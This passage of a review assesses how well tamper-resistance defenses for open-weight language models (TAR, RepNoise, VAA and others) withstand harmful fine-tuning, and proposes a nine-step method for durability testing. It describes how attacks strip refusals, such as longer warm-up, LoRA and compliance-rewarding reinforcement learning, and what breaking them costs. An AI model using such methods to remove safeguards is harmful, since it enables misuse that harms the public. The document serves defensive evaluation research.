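VAA was the one clear exception, keeping harmfulness low on the Zephyr model at every measurement. It trains a model to stay safe under small changes to its weights and concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which is how defenses such as SDD and CTRAP are supposed to work. So the defenses aren't equally weak, and VAA should be tested with a full search over settings before anyone relies on its result or dismisses it.

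Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general pattern to how the defenses are designed. They reviewed fifteen and found that each prepares the model for a limited attacker. Some assume a small disturbance of the weights or activations, and others a short simulated attack. RepNoise, SEAM and SDD rely on representations or links between abilities that the defender set up in training. Nothing maintains these protections after release, so an attacker who keeps training can eventually overcome them. The weakened test of Booster fits this account, since Booster simulates a single harmful update and did best against a short attack with little harmful data.

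*TamperTest*, another framework for testing open-weight models, also measures a model throughout the attack, which guards against a misleading stopping point. It combines the measurements into one number, the tamper resistance integral, so that testers can compare models over the whole run.

### Claimed and verified resistance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Stephen Casper and others, compares the resistance that developers claim with the several hundred fine-tuning steps of resistance that outside testers confirm. It adds that ordinary safety training and unlearning typically fail within dozens of steps.

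The comparison is a little unfair because the developers' figures (thousands or tens of thousands) are numbers of examples, while the outsiders' are numbers of steps. Hossain and colleagues restate both as steps, which makes the gap look wider than the review's wording supports. With batches of 64, the 500-step attacks in TAR's revised evaluation would use 32,000 examples, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. Tamirisa and colleagues claim in their published abstract that their method resists "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", which is about what the review says outsiders have confirmed for the best methods.

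Outside testers mainly showed that TAR's resistance to fine-tuning held in a narrower range of settings than claimed. The defense did resist 500 steps of the attacks its developers chose, but it resisted an average of only 66 steps of another group's attacks.

The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Casper is an author of the review, TamperBench, the study by Che and colleagues, and *Deep Ignorance*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated groups would be. The separate work by Zloczower's group partly makes up for this.

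Most released models come with no claim for outsiders to check. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model the reviewers knew of with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release.

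## How should a durability test be designed and reported?

Qi, Wei and colleagues ended their re-tests of RepNoise and TAR with a checklist of five recommendations. Testers should repeat each attack with different seeds and report the worst result. They should use attack code that many people already rely on. They should either search the whole range of attacks a developer claims to resist, or the developer should narrow the claim. They should run a broad set of ordinary benchmarks, and they should be slow to say that a model has "unlearned" anything. Together with the same team's other advice and with later work, this suggests a procedure of nine steps:

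1. Write down what the attacker can do, the budget, and the score that counts as a break.
2. Check that each attack works on a model without the defense.
3. Use well-tested training code, and keep the defense's data, the attack data and the test questions separate.
4. Repeat attacks with several seeds.
5. Search over every setting that the claim covers.
6. Design at least one attack around the way the defense works.
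7. Test the attacked models in more than one prompt format.
8. Measure ordinary abilities before and after the attack.
9. Publish every run, including the failures.

The order of the steps matters because a tester who picks the passing score after seeing the results can make almost any defense pass, and a long search wastes time if the attack doesn't work on any model.

### Terms and controls

The budget is the hardest part of the first step. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with "reasonable compute limits, such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". They exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of what it cost to pretrain the model, but the range between those two budgets is wide. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) assumes a much richer attacker, with specialist skills, strong training infrastructure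 and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, a million dollars buys over 300,000 hours, whereas the 1,000-step attacks on TAR took less than one. A defense could easily pass a test with the smaller budget and fail one with the larger, so a result is hard to interpret without the budget.

The re-tests of RepNoise followed the second step by running every attack on the undefended Llama model too, although the checklist doesn't list this step separately. An attack that fails on both the defended and undefended models provides no evidence about the defense.

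A test of unlearning needs a control other than the undefended model, which already has the knowledge the attack tries to restore. The control can be a model treated with a weaker unlearning method, such as LLMU, which Tamirisa and colleagues used when they tested TAR.

For the third step, OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are a good model of how to separate data. Wallace and colleagues trained on easier challenges from hacking competitions, used a separate public set to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final score. They also dropped challenges from the public set that overlapped with the others. A search over settings needs the same kind of split because the highest of 40 scores is partly luck. Picking the best attack on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes most of that luck.

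Attacks can leak between development and testing, just as questions can. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of their test attacks early on, and later added others that broke an interim version of TAR. This is a sensible way to build a defense, but it means the final list included attacks the team had already used to improve TAR. Good results on those attacks are weaker evidence that TAR would resist an attack nobody has thought of yet.

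*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. They compare a final round of such attacks to scoring a model on test data. If the developer then changes the defense, the tester has to design new attacks for the new version.

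### Searching without running everything

Testing 40 configurations with ten seeds each takes 400 runs, or about 11 days on one H100 at 40 minutes per run. A faster plan is to run each configuration once, then repeat only the five most promising ones with ten new seeds. That takes 90 runs, or two and a half days.

Running each configuration only once in the first round saves compute, but it can miss attacks that work on only some seeds. A configuration that succeeds on one seed in five has an 80% chance of failing that run, and the tester may then drop it. Checking the attacker's loss during each run should help. If the loss stays flat for most of a run and starts to fall just before the end, as it did in some attacks on TAR, the configuration is worth running with more seeds and more steps, even if its score is still low.

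In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues add an automated search over settings to the checklist. This is probably the biggest practical improvement since the original re-tests, because testers no longer have to guess which learning rate will break the safeguard. The search still covers only the settings included in its range, which left out warm-up.

### Attacks fitted to the defense

Developers of defenses for image classifiers have run adaptive attacks on their own defenses and still overestimated how well they worked. Developers tested almost none of their new defenses this way in 2017, but almost all of them by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been through such tests. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and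 brought most of them down to the level of a classifier with no defense. All but one of the groups that developed the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those in the original tests and needed no new techniques. They stayed as close as they could to ordinary gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed. The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The team suspects that published attacks encourage this mistake, because papers usually present only the version that finally worked and not how it was developed.

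One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values are kept, so the classifier's output changes abruptly and its gradient becomes useless to an attacker. But some attacks use only the classifier's outputs, and the team found that these could succeed where gradients were hard to use.

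The parallel with TAR is close. Qi, Wei and colleagues used a longer warm-up to prevent the early surge in the loss, which was a very simple adaptive attack. They call for such attacks in their conclusion, although their checklist has no separate item for them.

Two other lessons from the image work apply to fine-tuning. First, the attacker's loss should be consistent, meaning that doing better on it always makes the attack stronger. The loss in RepNoise's original tests wasn't consistent, because it counted padding and the text of the questions, and an attack could improve on both without making the model any more harmful. Second, training a model against weak simulated attacks won't make it resist strong ones, however many rounds of training it gets.

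Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need fitting to the particular defense. TamperBench's approach can still help with part of this work. Someone who understands the defense has to decide that a setting such as warm-up is worth varying, and a program can then find the best value. A developer could help by stating in advance why the defense should make fine-tuning fail and what would count as evidence against that explanation.

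The image researchers thought that some version of each of the thirteen defenses might help, but that anyone who claims so needs a strong adaptive test to back it up.

### Scoring the attacked model

Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that nobody can test every prompt template and suggest trying a few reasonable variations. At a minimum, these should include the format of the attack data and the format that ordinary chat software would use. For a claim of unlearning, they also recommend checking whether the score rises with a different format and whether it rises after fine-tuning on unrelated data. A rise in either case would refute the claim, but a model can pass both checks and still have the knowledge.

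A search over thousands of runs can't include every benchmark, so it needs one quick measure of utility. Hossain and colleagues use MMLU-Pro. They found that when an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, it also lowered scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A drop on MMLU-Pro is thus a fairly reliable sign that other abilities have dropped too. The figures don't show how often other abilities fall sharply while the MMLU-Pro score stays about the same. Something like that happened with TAR, which lost 11 points on MMLU but almost all its ability to solve arithmetic problems. A sensible compromise is to use the quick measure during the search and run the full set of benchmarks on the defended model before any attack and on the most harmful models the search finds.

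Developers should also report results for several strengths of the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues did this for the constant that controls how much TAR's training values resistance to tampering:

| Weight on tamper resistance | MMLU accuracy outside biosecurity, before attacks | Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

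The weaker setting provides most of the protection. Raising the setting from 1 to 4 lowers the attackers' average by another 4.7 points and general accuracy by 7.8 points. A reader who saw only the last row might think that TAR can't work without the larger loss of general accuracy. But the table has a weakness too, because its last column is an average over attacks.

### Mean, worst case or cost to break

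In the earlier example, 26 attacks at 25% accuracy and two LoRA attacks at 65% gave a mean of 27.9%. Adding another 26 variations of the attack that fails lowers the mean to 26.5%, though the model is just as easy to break. Averaging within each type of attack first, and then across the two types, gives 45%. Qi, Wei and colleagues make this point about TAR's results, and say that a fair average should account for such clusters.

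The alternatives are the worst case and the cost to break. The cost to break is the smallest amount of some resource, such as training steps, with which any attack in scope pushes the model past a score fixed in advance. The three measures can disagree completely. Suppose testers run 28 attacks of 1,000 steps on each of three invented defenses, and count 60% accuracy as a break:

| Defense | Accuracy after 1,000 steps | Mean | Worst case | Fewest steps to reach 60% |
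|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% in 26 attacks, 65% in two | 27.9% | 65% | 100 |
| B | 40% in all 28 | 40% | 40% | Not reached |
| C | 65% in all 28 | 65% | 65% | 900 |

Defense A has the best mean score, but an attacker who picks the right method breaks it in 100 steps. Ranking by the worst case correctly puts B first but doesn't distinguish A from C, even though C lasts nine times as long. The number of steps needed to break each defense distinguishes all three.

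This measure, however, depends heavily on the threshold. If 35% counted as a break, B would fail too, perhaps quickly. When no attack succeeds, the tester knows only that a break would take more training than was tested, so B's result should be reported as "more than 1,000 steps". Computing time is easier to compare than steps, because a step with a batch of 64 uses far more data and computing than a step with a batch of 6. It also makes resistance to 10,000 harmful examples sound much less impressive. Qi, Wei and colleagues roughly estimate that the 10,000-example attack on RepNoise takes 9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which is under four minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. Five attempts with different seeds would take less than 20 minutes.

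Seeds also affect how much time an attacker needs. If an attack succeeds with probability p and each attempt takes time t, a success takes t/p on average. A 40-minute attack that works one time in five therefore takes an average of 200 minutes per success, while a 90-minute attack that works nine times in ten takes 100. An attacker who first has to search for good settings also spends time on the search, but anyone who copies those settings later doesn't.

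For most purposes, a report should lead with the worst case and the resources needed to break the safeguard, and give the mean as supporting information. Hossain and colleagues report both a worst case and an average. Their average is more informative than TAR's because it takes the most harmful eligible run for each type of attack, then averages across types, so a tester can't dilute it by adding near-copies of a failed attack. They suggest that this average indicates how much searching an attacker would need to do.

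Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend going further for image classifiers and taking the worst attack for each image separately. For language models, this would mean assuming the attacker has several fine-tuned versions and sends every request to all of them. If two versions each comply with 60 out of 100 harmful requests and never refuse the same one, the attacker gets answers to all 100, while the ordinary worst case, based on a single version, is 60%. This method makes sense for refusals, because an attacker can easily see which version complied. It would exaggerate the danger on a multiple-choice test, where the attacker doesn't know which version gave the right answer.

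### What to publish

A useful record of a run includes its configuration, seed, software version, scores at several points during training, and, if the tester discarded the run, the reason. Failed runs are worth publishing because they show what the search covered and let other people compute a different average or apply a different utility limit. Publishing them can also help the next tester avoid repeating work. Testers can reduce later disputes by releasing their code and asking a defense's developers to confirm that it was reimplemented correctly, as Qi, Wei and colleagues did for both defenses.

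Some details of a durability test can be too dangerous to publish. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacks on OpenAI's model only in outline and didn't release the resulting weights, to avoid helping attackers. That is reasonable for a model trained to be as dangerous as possible, but it means outsiders can't check the work. A compromise is to publish all scores and settings but withhold the attack data and the attacked models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, did something similar when it released a set of 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks without the answers.

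### Objections to testing this hard

A durability test should start by fixing the attacker's budget, because an attacker with unlimited resources could break any safeguard by searching long enough. With a fixed budget, a safeguard can pass or fail. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, withstood thousands of training steps in their developers' attacks. But if the budget is so high that every safeguard fails, say a million dollars, the test no longer distinguishes good safeguards from bad ones, and it is more useful to report how much each one costs to break.

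Some teams, especially university groups, may lack the computing power for a search. But defenses of this kind already take a lot of computing to build. The simulated attacks in TAR's training total 48,000 steps, as many as 48 full attacks of 1,000 steps each, so a team that can train TAR can probably also run a modest search. Shared toolkits reduce the labor, though not the computing. A team that can't run even a modest search can make a narrower claim, since a claim about one fine-tuning method at a few learning rates takes far fewer runs to support than a claim about fine-tuning in general.

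Some defenders would object that a defense can be worth having even if it only makes an attack take more effort. Tamirisa and colleagues take roughly this view of TAR. They write that tamper resistance increases the initial effort required but that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other measures. They also have evidence that a defender can delay attackers for longer. When they trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer with each increase.

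A safeguard that only delays an attacker can still be useful, but developers who make this argument should measure and report how much time and computing power it takes to break the safeguard. They should also say who the delay would stop. Forty minutes on a rented chip might discourage someone who is merely curious, but it won't stop a determined group. A safeguard may also be meant to withstand accidental damage. To test for this, the tester should fine-tune on typical harmless data with ordinary settings and report how often the safeguard fails.

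A durability claim can be too narrow to be useful. A claim for TAR could hold up in every re-test so far if it listed the permitted data, learning rates, schedule, method and number of steps. That claim might be true, but it would be almost useless to a company deciding whether to release a model, because attackers can use other settings. A claim therefore has to be narrow enough to test but broad enough to cover what a real attacker would probably try first. Almost any such claim should cover LoRA and a standard warm-up, since both are routine.

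### How developers test now

In OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, Wallace and colleagues mostly set aside the question of durability. They assumed that an attacker could remove the model's refusals, and confirmed it with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate how much harm it could do without safeguards.

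In biology, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of its own models, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and lower on the other three. On four outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open models already available, and this contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

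The study follows several of the nine steps well, particularly stating the attacker's budget and holding back test data. But the team didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so it underestimated what they could do, which probably makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. The comparison is also limited to what was available in 2025. A model that adds little to that isn't necessarily safe, and a series of releases that each add a little could together add a lot. Finally, the study shows that a very well-equipped attacker can remove the refusals, but it doesn't report a cost to break, so readers can't tell how little anyone else would need to spend.

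Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer outsiders a cheaper way to ask a similar question. Their software, which FAR.AI released, removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. It tunes the fine-tuning settings automatically, a feature the team added because of the earlier re-tests of TAR and RepNoise. It then estimates the model's effective dangerous capability as

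accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests the model complies with.

The safety gap is the increase in effective capability when the safeguards are removed. Suppose a model scores 70% on WMDP-Bio both before and after removal, but its compliance rises from 10% to 95%. Its effective capability rises from 0.07 to 0.665, a gap of about 0.6. In the team's tests of the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which covered models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size.

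Under the formula, a model that guesses every answer and never refuses scores 0.25, despite having none of the knowledge being tested. A small gap can mean that the safeguard held, that the model had little of that knowledge, or that it complied with most requests to begin with. Reports should therefore give both values as well as the difference.

Dombrowski and colleagues also looked for evidence of tests like these in public documents from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found none showing that any of the three had evaluated its open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The companies may have done so privately, or since the review, which dates from 2025.

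### What public bodies ask for

In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on misuse that, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues, began to suggest durable safeguards as one way to manage the risks of open-weight models. The law may also push developers to use such safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that American tort law already requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company whose safeguards are easy to remove could be liable for the resulting harm. If courts accept that argument, how the company tested its safeguards will matter a great deal.

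The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. In May it published an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's safeguards against misuse are good enough. In August it wrote about open-weight models and cited the results of *Deep Ignorance* on filtered training data. It noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had all reported looking into filtering, but had not made public the details of their methods or how they evaluate them.

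OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is a partial exception. The company had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in the model's training, and Wallace and colleagues checked the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little. Publishing this result is useful because it shows that "we filtered the data" can describe anything from a light reduction to the thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

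Governments also test some open-weight models. In 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Such assessments measure what a model can do, not how long its refusals would survive fine-tuning.

No government has yet settled what a developer must show before publishing a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in the European Union, the United States, China, Britain and international forums, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment. Regulators who adopted this scheme would have to decide which attacks a model must withstand at each tier, and what budget to assume for the attacker.
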